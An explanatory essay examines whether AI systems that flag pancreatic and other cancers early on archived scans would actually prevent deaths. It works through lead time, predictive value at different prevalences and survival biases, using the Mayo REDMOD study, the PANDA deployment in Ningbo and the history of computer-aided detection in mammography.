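# Why early detection by medical AI in retrospective studies may not save lives

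## The steps between an earlier flag and a death avoided

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can sometimes flag a cancer on a scan taken months or years before the patient's diagnosis. To show this, researchers collect old scans of people who later turned out to have cancer, mix in scans of people who did not, run the software on all of them and count what it flags. News outlets report the result as earlier detection. Medical Daily's *AI Is Now Detecting Cancer Years Before Doctors Can* (2026) has a typical headline, and it draws partly on a Mayo Clinic study of pancreatic cancer that Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* also covers. In June, HealthDay (2026) described AI scores that may start rising up to ten years before a breast cancer diagnosis. In September, Gefen (2026) reported in *AI spots esophageal cancer on CT scans months before diagnosis*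 that an AI system had picked up 90% of oesophageal cancer cases on chest scans.

Nobody in an archive study gets treatment any sooner, because the scans are old and the patients' outcomes have already happened. Most readers will take headlines about earlier detection to mean that fewer people will die, and the researchers hope so too. Ajit Goenka, the pancreatic study's senior author, says in a Mayo Clinic release that the greatest barrier to saving lives has been the inability to see this cancer while it is still curable. He may well be right, but inferring that an earlier flag would prevent a death takes several steps, and any one of them can fail.

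### The timeline of one cancer

In a hypothetical case, a man's tumour starts to grow when he is 55. For nine years it is too small for any test to find. From 64 a scan could show it, though he feels well. At 67 he has symptoms, sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis, and at 69 he dies of the disease.

The three years from 64 to 67 are the preclinical detectable phase, or sojourn time, when a test could find the disease but it causes no symptoms. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* labels the start of this phase T0, its end T1 and the date of a screening test T2. Lead time is how much earlier a test finds a disease than symptoms or usual care would have, so here it is T1 minus T2. A scan at 65 gives the man a lead time of two years. His lead time could not exceed three years, because a scan before 64 would find nothing and his symptoms would bring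 him to the doctor at 67.

The length of the phase depends on the test as well as the tumour. In *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022) call it the window of opportunity for screening, and note that it is longer for a test that can find very early cancers. The new software is meant to lengthen it by moving T0 back. There may be plenty of room to do so, since Goenka told Live Science that pancreatic cancer begins 10 to 15 years before diagnosis. The window is hard to measure because doctors treat a cancer once they find it, so nobody can observe how long it would otherwise have gone without symptoms. Researchers have to infer the duration from screening statistics, and when Geurts and colleagues compared methods on the same French colorectal cancer data, one gave 2 years and others about 5.

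Lead time has the same problem for any one person. Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026), in *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, describe it as a comparison between a world with the screening programme and one without, though each patient lives in only one of them. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2025), says it is impossible to know what would have happened without screening. Archive studies observe the world without AI, where the date of the ordinary diagnosis is on file. They measure the gap between the old scan and that diagnosis, which equals the lead time only if a flag would have produced a diagnosis immediately.

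Whether the scan saves the man also depends on when his cancer becomes incurable, often because it has spread. If that happened at 62, the scan at 65 gives him two more years of knowing he has cancer, and he still dies at 69. If it happened at 66, the scan could save his life. If the cancer was still curable at 67, ordinary care would have cured him without the scan. A test prevents a death only when the cancer becomes incurable after the test and before the usual diagnosis. Fast-growing cancers may become incurable early. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)* says that high-grade tumours can spread quickly whatever their stage at diagnosis, so finding them small may not improve the outcome.

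### Counting among 1,000 people

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A false positive is a flag in a person without the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, so it estimates a flagged patient's chance of having it.

In the pancreatic study the AI had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 81.1%. Apply those figures to 1,000 people of whom 10 have the cancer, a share that would suit a high-risk group better than the general public:

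| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 187 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 803 | 806 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The software finds 7 of the 10 cancers but flags 194 people, so its positive predictive value is about 4%. Radiologists reading the same scans had a sensitivity of 39%, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, and an average specificity of 92.2%, according to Live Science. Among the same 1,000 people, they would find 4 cancers and produce 77 false positives. The software therefore finds three more cancers than the radiologists would, with 110 more false positives.

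Predictive value moves with prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Archive studies usually include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, because researchers need enough cases to analyze. The pancreatic test set included 493 people, 63 of whom later developed cancer (HealthDay, May 2026). At that proportion, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 36%. If one person in 1,000 has the cancer, the value falls to roughly 0.4%, or one true case for every 260 flags. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a biomarker researcher at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the disease is too uncommon for general screening and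 that surveillance should focus on high-risk groups.

None of these numbers measures how long people live. Survival and mortality do, but people often confuse them. Survival is measured from diagnosis among people who have been diagnosed, so five-year survival is the share of them still alive five years later. Mortality is the number of deaths among everyone offered the test. A new test can change survival without changing when anyone dies, because it changes who is diagnosed and when. It can't change mortality in this way, because the group is fixed before anyone is tested.

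Three effects can raise survival figures even when no deaths are prevented. Lead-time bias makes survival look longer because it is counted from an earlier diagnosis, even if the patient dies on the same date. Length bias arises because slow-growing disease stays detectable for longer, so tests are more likely to find it. Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. It differs from a false positive because the patient does have the disease, such as a cancer confirmed under the microscope.

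Many doctors also mistake better survival for proof that a test saves lives. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a survey in which researchers showed 412 primary care doctors the results of two hypothetical screening tests. Of these doctors, 76% took better five-year survival as proof and 81% took lower mortality as proof, but only lower mortality is proof. They were also three times as likely to recommend the test with the survival data as the one with the mortality data.

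Mortality figures can also mislead when they give only the relative reduction. *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022) gives a hypothetical example with 75 deaths per 10,000 people without screening and 50 with it. That is a relative reduction of 33% and an absolute reduction of 0.25%. Both are correct, but only the absolute figure can be weighed against the number of people harmed.

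### Healthy people, old scans and sick patients

The same software can be used for both screening and diagnosis. Screening invites people without symptoms to take a test. Diagnosis starts with a patient who already feels ill, so the disease is far more common among those tested and most of the possible lead time has gone. The WHO Regional Office for Europe estimates that screening examines thousands of people for roughly every one examined for early diagnosis.

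Much of the 2026 work re-reads scans that doctors ordered for another reason. Mayo Clinic designed its pancreatic cancer model to run on existing abdominal CT scans, particularly those of high-risk patients such as people with newly diagnosed diabetes. Gefen presents the oesophageal system as a way to get more information from one scan without extra radiation. These patients have no symptoms of the cancer the tool looks for, so a flag puts them in the same position as a positive screening test would. A proper screening programme has follow-up tests and treatment in place for people who test positive, and the WHO Regional Office for Europe holds that screening works only if every part of that pathway works. A hospital that starts using a re-reading tool may have none of this in place.

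People with an abdominal CT on file also differ from healthy volunteers because they usually had a medical problem. Some will die of that problem before a slow-growing cancer causes symptoms. Overdiagnosis is more common in people with limited life expectancy, according to the National Cancer Institute, so AI may find harmless tumours more often in these patients than in volunteers of the same age.

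### Three kinds of study

In a retrospective reader study, AI and clinicians read stored images from patients whose outcomes are already known. Many of these images are prediagnostic scans, which were made before the patient's diagnosis and read as normal at the time. This kind of study is quick, fairly cheap and puts no patient at risk. It measures sensitivity and specificity but does not change any patient's care.

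A prospective study enrols people and then follows them over time, so researchers can see how often the software raises a flag in ordinary work, what doctors do about it and what they find. Mayo Clinic is taking its pancreatic model into a prospective study called AI-PACED, which follows patients at elevated risk and assesses early detection, false positives and clinical outcomes. A prospective study also needs a comparison group to show how patients would have fared without the AI.

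Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a test, so a randomised trial compares two groups. It assigns people by chance to the new test or to usual care, so that the groups start out alike and any difference in deaths too large to be explained by chance must come from the test and what followed it. Random assignment matters because people who choose screening tend to look after their health in other ways too. In American registry data cited by the National Cancer Institute, patients with early-stage prostate, thyroid and breast cancer had ten-year relative survival above 100%, meaning that they outlived comparable people in the general population, presumably because they were healthier in other respects.

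The institute ranks randomised trials first among five levels of evidence, with cohort and case-control studies third. It acknowledges that randomised trials can be too large, slow and expensive to run for every question. They also provide evidence only about the outcomes researchers measure, so a trial that counts only cancers found does not show whether fewer patients died.

### The argument, premise by premise

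To get from "AI found these cancers early" to "using this AI will do good by preventing deaths", one needs something like the following:

1. The accuracy measured on stored images holds in use.
2. A flag leads to earlier treatment.
3. Earlier treatment postpones death.
4. The extra cases found are ones that would have killed.
5. The gain exceeds the harm.

Most of this reasoning is neither new nor specific to AI. Wilson and Jungner published ten principles for deciding when to screen in 1968. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's simplified version requires proof that early treatment works better than late treatment, facilities to provide early treatment, and good randomised trials showing that benefit outweighs harm. The National Cancer Institute lists two requirements, earlier detection and a better outcome from earlier treatment, and describes them as necessary but not sufficient.

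The first premise is the one AI developers are best placed to test. According to BMJ Group, the pancreatic researchers say their model needs testing in high-risk patients before wide use.

The second step is difficult for this model because the software flags scans before any mass is visible. A surgeon is unlikely to remove a normal-looking pancreas based on a score alone, and a biopsy needs a target. The likely response is to repeat scans at intervals until something shows, which uses up the lead time. The study's median of about 16 months between scan and diagnosis is therefore better read as an upper limit on the usable lead time.

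For the third premise, the pancreatic cancer researchers cite modelling in which raising the share of tumours found while still localised from 10% to 50% would more than double survival. This estimate has the weaknesses of survival measures just described. It also assumes that tumours found early by AI would respond to treatment as well as those that doctors now happen to find early.

The fourth premise need not hold for every case. A test can overdiagnose some people and still save others, but if most of the extra cancers it finds are harmless, finding them mostly prevents no deaths. Japan's screening of infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, is the standard cautionary example. It found the disease in ten times as many infants as doctors diagnosed in unscreened populations, and the National Cancer Institute reports no reduction in deaths from it. Archive studies are poorly suited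 to detecting overdiagnosis because their cancer cases come from people whose disease did come to a doctor's attention.

A randomised trial that counts deaths tests the first four premises together, though a disappointing result will not show which one failed. The fifth remains a matter of judgement. If doctors treated half of the 7 flagged cancers in the table early, and early treatment changed the outcome for a quarter of those, a little under one death would be avoided per 1,000 people. Both fractions are invented, but neither is especially pessimistic. There would also be 187 false positives, and 3 patients whose clear result may lead them to ignore symptoms later, a risk that IARC (2025) warns of for negative tests generally. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends heavily on what happens to the 187 people with false positives. Another scan would mean some worry and a day at the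 hospital, but an operation on a healthy pancreas could kill them.

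## What retrospective reader studies measure

The pancreatic cancer figures above come from a study that Sovanlal Mukherjee and colleagues at Mayo Clinic published in *Gut* in April 2026. Their program is called REDMOD, short for Radiomics-based Early Detection Model. The study is worth examining closely because it is one of the better ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from a surgical department in Brussels, Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026) describe it and two earlier Mayo studies as methodologically rigorous. Most of its limits come from its design, so other archive studies share them.

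### How Mayo Clinic built and tested REDMOD

The researchers started with people who had developed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer, and looked for abdominal CT scans taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. They kept a scan only if the original report mentioned no mass or other suspicious feature, which left 219 prediagnostic scans. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the researchers distinguish these "visually occult" cancers from missed ones, because an expert who looks again still sees no mass. They matched the cases by age, sex and scan date to 1,243 controls who had not developed the disease up to three years after their scan. The matching was fairly loose, since the cases had an average age of 69 and the controls 64, according to BMJ Group.

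Radiomics turns an image into a long list of numbers describing texture and shape. REDMOD outlines the pancreas automatically and computes 968 of these numbers, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. The team cut the list to 40 with a procedure that favours features related to the outcome and drops redundant ones. About 90% of those 40 came from images put through wavelet filters, which separate coarse texture from fine. Two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting, then combine the 40 numbers into a risk score, and the model flags patients whose score passes a threshold.

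The team trained the model on 969 scans and tested it on another 493, 63 of them from people who later had cancer. The software flagged 46 of those 63 scans (73.0%) and cleared 81.1% of the 430 controls, leaving about 81 false alarms. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60.0% to 78.7%, and the one for specificity from 75.2% to 93.1%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen cancer scan would score higher than a randomly chosen control scan 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

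Some press accounts gave a specificity of about 88% instead of 81%, a figure that comes from a public National Institutes of Health dataset of 80 patients, where the software cleared 87.5%. In a larger outside group of 539 patients, it cleared 81.3%. Ten false alarms among 80 people is compatible with a true specificity of about 79% to 93%, so the two results don't conflict, but the larger group deserves more weight. A hospital would have a third fewer false alarms at 87.5% than at 81.1%. Khan and colleagues describe the external validation as a test of specificity, so the sensitivity is still based on those 63 cases.

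Mayo's earlier models scored higher than REDMOD. Khan and colleagues list an AUC of 0.98 for the first, 0.91 for the second and 0.82 for REDMOD, and Mayo Clinic's *AI applied to prediagnostic CTs may help diagnose pancreatic cancer* (2022) gave a specificity of 96.2% on a public dataset. The three studies used different methods and samples, so the decline more likely reflects easier early tests than worse software. In the second model's main test set, the cancer patients were about 67 on average and the controls about 56, according to a table in the meta-analysis *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*. The pancreas changes with age, so a model could score well there partly by recognising older people. REDMOD's five-year age gap makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. Khan and colleagues also warn that radiomic features shift with slice thickness and scanner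 settings, and that researchers have traced some radiomic "signatures" to confounders.

Even so, the study shows that CT scans radiologists had called normal contain information related to later pancreatic cancer, and that software can extract some of it from scans made at several hospitals.

### Where the 475 days come from

In the study, REDMOD reportedly found cancers a median of 475 days before diagnosis. That interval depends mostly on which scans the researchers collected, rather than on the software.

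Of the 219 prediagnostic scans, 87 were taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 76 were taken 12 to 24 months before, and 56 were taken more than 24 months before. The median scan, the 110th in order of time, falls about a third of the way into the 12-to-24-month group, at a little under 16 months, or roughly 475 days, before diagnosis. In the test set, the software flagged similar shares of each group (75%, 75% and 68%), so the cancers it flagged had about the same median time before diagnosis as the whole collection. A program that flagged patients at random would have had about the same median.

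The second Mayo model, which used a neural network instead of radiomics, also had a median of 475 days between scan and diagnosis, on 233 prediagnostic scans. Presumably the two studies drew on many of the same patients. If the researchers had accepted only scans from the last year before diagnosis, the median would have been much shorter, even with the same software. Counting survival from the date of the scan would add a median of 475 days to it without postponing any death.

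The claim of detection "up to three years" early rests on very few people. Judging from the published percentages, about 19 test patients had scans more than 24 months before diagnosis, and the software flagged 13 of them. That result is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 46% to 85%. The widely quoted threefold advantage over radiologists this long before diagnosis, 68% against 23%, comes from the same 19 or so patients. The researchers cautioned that small numbers limit the analyses at longer lead times.

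### The comparison with radiologists

The doctors who first read these scans had flagged none of the cancers, because the researchers excluded any scan that had raised suspicion. In the study, two board-certified abdominal radiologists read the test scans without knowing the outcomes and flagged 38.9% of the cancers. They also flagged about 8% of the controls, so chance explains some, but not most, of this improvement. Reading scans in an experiment also differs from reading them in a clinic. In the study, one patient in eight was later diagnosed with cancer, false alarms had no consequences, and the readers probably paid more attention to the pancreas than usual. A radiologist in a clinic has to answer whatever question the referring doctor asked about the whole abdomen, usually with access to the patient's history and earlier scans. Mammography reader studies have the same problem.

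Excluding suspicious scans also biases the comparison against the radiologists. The set leaves out any early cancer that a radiologist spotted on the first reading, with no matching exclusion for cancers that the software would have found easily. The radiologists' 38.9% is therefore their sensitivity for cancers on scans that other radiologists had already read as normal. This is a fair test of REDMOD's intended use, which is to recheck normal scans, but it doesn't show that the software is generally better than radiologists at finding early pancreatic cancer.

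The software and the radiologists also used different thresholds for suspecting cancer. One way to compare them is the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of cancer. The ratio is 0.73 ÷ 0.189, or 3.9, for REDMOD and 0.389 ÷ 0.078, or 5.0, for the radiologists. A radiologist's suspicion was somewhat stronger evidence of cancer than a flag from the software, and the software found more cancers partly because it flagged more people.

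A fairer comparison would raise the software's threshold until it produced as few false alarms as the radiologists did. REDMOD would then find about half of the cancers if scores in people with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough assumption. That is still more than the radiologists' 39%, but by much less than the "nearly twice" reported in the press releases.

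Two readers is also a small sample, and another pair might have done better or worse. PANORAMA, a larger comparison that Khan and colleagues describe, used 68 radiologists from 12 countries and found an AUC of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists. It tested ordinary detection on contrast-enhanced CT, not detection on prediagnostic scans, so a smaller gap between AI and radiologists is unsurprising.

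### People missing from the archive

The researchers chose patients by their outcomes, so the controls exclude anyone who died of something else or changed hospitals within three years of the scan. Many of those patients were probably quite ill. The study included only scans that had been reported as normal, but a hospital that ran the software on every abdominal CT would also score people with cysts, stents and inflamed pancreases. The false-positive rate among them could be quite different.

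Pancreatic cancer is too rare for many of the 81 false alarms to have been real cancers that needed more than three years to appear, even though Goenka thinks the disease begins 10 to 15 years before diagnosis. Even among people with new diabetes, who are at high risk, only about 0.6% get the cancer within three years. At that rate, about 3 of the 430 controls would develop it in the three years after their follow-up ended.

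The design also leaves out patients who never had a scan. Re-reading stored images can help only people who have them, and they may be a small minority of pancreatic cancer patients. *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer Who Underwent Imaging* found that about 8% of patients had imaging in the 18 months before diagnosis that failed to reveal the cancer. If REDMOD flagged 73% of those, it would reach about 6% of all pancreatic cancers. The share would be higher where doctors order more CT scans, or if the software looked back further than 18 months. In a third of these patients, the scans had shown a lesion or a widened duct that nobody recognised, so more careful reading by people could have caught some of these cancers.

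### From 493 scans to 100,000 people

If the researchers had not enriched the test set with cancers, they would have needed 63,000 scans to include 63 cases, assuming one cancer per 1,000 people. The study's title describes a "low-prevalence setting", and the prevalence is low compared with similar studies, but 13% of the test patients were later diagnosed with cancer. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet tested the model at the prevalence expected in practice.

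The table applies the sensitivity of 73.0% and specificity of 81.1% to 100,000 people at four levels of prevalence, with false alarms rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Share who have the cancer | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73 | 27 | 18,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.62% | 453 | 167 | 18,800 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 730 | 270 | 18,700 | 3.8% |
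| 3% | 2,190 | 810 | 18,300 | 10.7% |

The four groups produce nearly the same number of false alarms, because almost everyone in each group is free of the cancer, but they differ in how many cancers a hospital finds. In the 1% group, doctors would have to investigate about 27 flagged people for each cancer found. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force already advises against pancreatic cancer screening for adults without symptoms or known high-risk features, because the disease is rare and false positives do harm.

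The 0.62% row comes from real patients in REGARD, a study described in Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Confirming the Link Between New-Onset Diabetes and Pancreatic Cancer* (2026). It followed 18,838 adults over 50 whose blood sugar had recently crossed the threshold for diabetes. Pancreatic cancer can cause diabetes, so new diabetes is one of the few early signs available. Over a median of 2.3 years, doctors diagnosed the cancer in 82 participants, and the researchers estimate a three-year incidence of 0.62%. Selecting people by new diabetes alone therefore leaves the prevalence below 1%.

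The 3% row matches an example in Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026), which is about Goenka's work. In it, a patient's other risk factors put the three-year risk at 3%, and the AI result might raise it to between 12% and 15%. The published sensitivity and specificity give a little under 11%. At the same sensitivity, reaching 12% would take a specificity of about 83%, and reaching 15% would take about 87%, which is close to the result from the 80-patient dataset. The example is therefore attainable, but towards the optimistic end of the evidence.

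A patient in the same group with a negative result from the software would still have a risk of about 1%. This is higher than the average for people with new diabetes, so a doctor shouldn't stop following up with the patient because of a negative result.

### A flag on a normal-looking pancreas

Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer describes REDMOD as a risk-enrichment tool, which picks out people for closer follow-up. Mayo's team doesn't present it as a diagnostic test. Goenka envisions the radiologist writing the usual report and the software separately producing a score. A patient could then get a normal report and a high score from the same scan.

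Goenka suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging or endoscopic ultrasound as the next step. In an endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe down the throat to view the pancreas from inside the stomach and can take a tissue sample with a needle. But the score is for the pancreas as a whole and doesn't show where to sample, so a sample without cancer cells wouldn't rule out cancer.

Repeating the CT scan may not show whether a positive result is a false alarm. REDMOD gave the same result on 90–92% of scans when researchers compared images of the same patient taken months apart. Mayo counts this stability as a strength, and it is one for monitoring. But if it also holds for people without cancer, most who get a false alarm will get another at the next scan. A stable score also leaves it unclear whether the software is detecting an early cancer or a lasting feature of the pancreas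 that makes cancer more likely. In the second case, there is nothing yet for a surgeon to remove.

Breast and lung screening also produce many false alarms, but doctors have standard steps for resolving them. Goenka says no equivalent exists yet for flagged pancreases. That seems to me the most serious obstacle to REDMOD reducing deaths, and better accuracy alone wouldn't remove it.

### High-risk groups and the AI-PACED trial

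The researchers suggest two ways to limit false alarms. First, a hospital could raise the default threshold, at which the false-positive rate is 19%. The software would then flag fewer healthy people but miss more cancers. Second, hospitals could use REDMOD only in high-risk patients, in whom a flag is more likely to be correct. The researchers' preferred group is people with new diabetes and a high ENDPAC score, which combines age, weight change and blood sugar to estimate the risk of pancreatic cancer. In Britain, official guidelines already recommend urgent abdominal imaging for people with new diabetes and unexplained weight loss. These patients' scans often look normal, and a second reading by software would fit naturally into that process.

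Testing only people with newly diagnosed diabetes would not help most pancreatic cancer patients, because only about a quarter of them develop diabetes in the three years before their cancer diagnosis. It would also shorten the lead time. In REGARD, diabetes appeared an average of eight months before the cancer diagnosis. If doctors order the first scan because of the diabetes, the scan can advance the diagnosis by at most eight months on average, about half of the 475 days in the headlines.

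Mayo is now trying this approach in the prospective study AI-PACED. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer*, participants are 50 to 85 years old, have an ENDPAC score of at least 3, and developed diabetes no more than 180 days before enrolling. The National Cancer Institute lists three groups. The first has contrast-enhanced CT scans and blood tests at the start, at 6 months and at 12 months. The second has only the blood tests, and the third has neither. Researchers follow everyone's medical records for up to 36 months.

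Tundra Space's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* is due to enrol 100 people at one site and run from March 2026 to March 2029. Patients choose their own group, so those who opt for scans may differ from the rest in health or in how much they worry about it. At a three-year risk of 3%, about three of the 100 would develop pancreatic cancer, or one per group. That is too few to compare the share of cancers found at stage 0 or I with and without scans, which is one of the study's aims.

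The official title calls AI-PACED a feasibility study, and it suits that purpose. Unlike the archive, it can show whether patients come back for repeat scans, how often the software raises a false alarm in them and what tests follow. The Early Detection Initiative, a prospective study at several centres, screens people with new high blood sugar or diabetes using the ENDPAC score and abdominal imaging. It aims to determine whether such screening could detect the cancer earlier, and it has stopped recruiting, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer*.

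### PANDA in Ningbo

PANDA, the other well-known system for this cancer, has gone further into practice. Researchers at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, developed it to find pancreatic lesions on non-contrast CT scans, which are cheaper and use less radiation than contrast CT but show the pancreas less clearly. A radiologist marked the lesions on contrast scans of more than 2,000 patients, and engineers transferred the marks to the same patients' non-contrast scans to train the model. PANDA therefore learned to recognise lesions that a person can see on a better image, whereas REDMOD looks for changes in texture before a lesion is visible. This probably makes PANDA's task easier and its flags more useful, because a doctor has a particular spot to examine.

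In an archive test on 20,530 consecutive patients, PANDA had a specificity of 99.9%, and Caixin Global's *AI Boosts Early Detection Rate for a Particularly Deadly Cancer* (2025) gives its sensitivity as 92.9%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, those figures would mean 93 cancers found and 100 false alarms among 100,000 people, compared with 73 and 18,900 for REDMOD. Using consecutive patients avoids the artificial case mix of an enriched set but doesn't guarantee difficult cases. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California San Diego, told The New York Times that some of the tumours should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists.

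The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University also began a clinical trial of PANDA in live use in November 2024, running it on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Wang reported in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, for The New York Times, that it had analysed more than 180,000 chest and abdominal scans by early 2026. It raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up, and they found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage.

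Roughly one alert in 60 led to a cancer diagnosis, as did one follow-up in 12 or 13. A specificity of 99.9% would mean about 180 false alarms in 180,000 scans, but the hospital had over 1,300 alerts that did not end in a cancer diagnosis. Some of these alerts identified real abnormalities such as pancreatitis, so they aren't all errors of the kind that the archive test counted, but they still take up doctors' time. The hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact every patient who needs follow-up, according to Zhu Kelei, who heads its pancreatic department. Specialists reviewed the alerts before calling anyone in, which spared about 1,100 patients a worrying phone call. REDMOD at its default threshold would have flagged some 34,000 of the same scans, though nobody proposes to use it on unselected patients.

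Zhu told Wang that one can "100% say AI saved their lives". The Ningbo figures can't support that. The patients had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so some would have been diagnosed soon anyway, and only several of the scans had caused no concern before the software flagged them. The patient whose story opens Wang's article had a neuroendocrine tumour, which is rarer and less aggressive than the usual kind. The reported figures have no comparison group and don't include cancers that PANDA missed, so even its sensitivity in Ningbo is unknown.

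Larger studies are under way. Zhejiang University's trial of an upgraded version started in November 2025 and plans to include 100,000 participants, according to Clinical Trials Finder. The trial first compares the two versions on past scans. Doctors then record the new version's results in real time to look for lesions they might have missed. According to TrialX, Shanghai Changhai Hospital leads another study, with DAMO Academy and five regional hospitals, of people having routine CT scans for reasons unrelated to the pancreas. As of October 2026, Khan and colleagues had found no imaging study in which using AI for pancreatic cancer changed the stage at diagnosis, the share of patients who could have surgery, or survival.

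## Whether accuracy on stored images carries over to clinical use

Software for finding pancreatic cancer is too new for anyone to know whether it will perform as well in hospitals as it has on stored images. But American radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms since 1998, and several large studies have compared its results in ordinary practice with those of early tests.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

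The first generation of this software was computer-aided detection, or CAD. It marked areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and the radiologist decided whether any of the marks needed follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets of old mammograms.

Some of the publicity for computer-aided detection (CAD) resembles coverage of AI in 2026. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, a 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which CAD marked 71% of the cancers that readers had missed on mammograms taken at least a year before diagnosis. Like REDMOD's 475-day lead time, this result came from stored images.

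Radiologists were slow to adopt computer-aided detection (CAD) until payment for it increased. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

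Evidence from clinical practice came later. In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics started using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare their results before and after the change, and with those of the 36 clinics that never used it. After adopting CAD, the seven clinics called back 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and did a fifth more biopsies. The number of cancers they found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 women with cancer, so the rise could easily be chance.

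The kind of cancer found changed more than the number of cancers. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form still confined to the milk ducts that tends to grow slowly, rose from 28% of the cancers found to 37%. The researchers estimated that clinics using CAD would recall 157 more women and do 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found, which might be DCIS.

These results come from CAD's first years, when radiologists were still learning to use it and many mammograms were on film, which may have limited its benefit. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, though slightly more of them were DCIS when they used CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's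 first year with the software did not change the results.

Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. The difference could mean that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers, but the researchers advise caution because this is a subgroup result. Clinics may also have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

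AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a more favorable study, published by Gromet in 2008, in which CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Fenton's team then repeated its work on a larger scale. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that in 1.6 million mammograms from seven states, CAD was associated with more false positives and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer. None of these studies assigned women to CAD at random, so differences between clinics could explain part of the results. Still, a benefit as large as the early tests implied should have shown up in samples of this size.

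### Why the marks did not help

The early studies measured whether CAD marked a cancer, but a mark only helps a patient if the radiologist acts on it. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20% and so finds roughly one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. CAD would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist who investigated even a tenth of these would check hundreds of false marks for each additional cancer. In practice, radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the marks, and they presumably dismissed some of the correct ones too.

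CAD could also mislead radiologists by leaving a lesion unmarked. In a large reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. CAD was especially likely to mark calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS, which may be why it shifted the mix of detected cancers toward DCIS.

Imaging facilities and Medicare were slow to act on the negative studies. In 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities still used CAD, according to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*. Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018, when it was adding over $400 million a year to health costs, according to UCLA Health.

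### Is AI different?

Elmore and Lee (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* that AI is following the same path, with early success in reader studies and rapid adoption before anyone has measured outcomes. Lee told UW Medicine that FDA approval is "a very low bar" for this software because the agency isn't set up to check whether it works across a population. He also said that hospitals compete for patients by advertising new technology, so a radiology department may feel pressure to buy AI regardless of the evidence. He and Elmore propose that Medicare tie payment to better patient outcomes.

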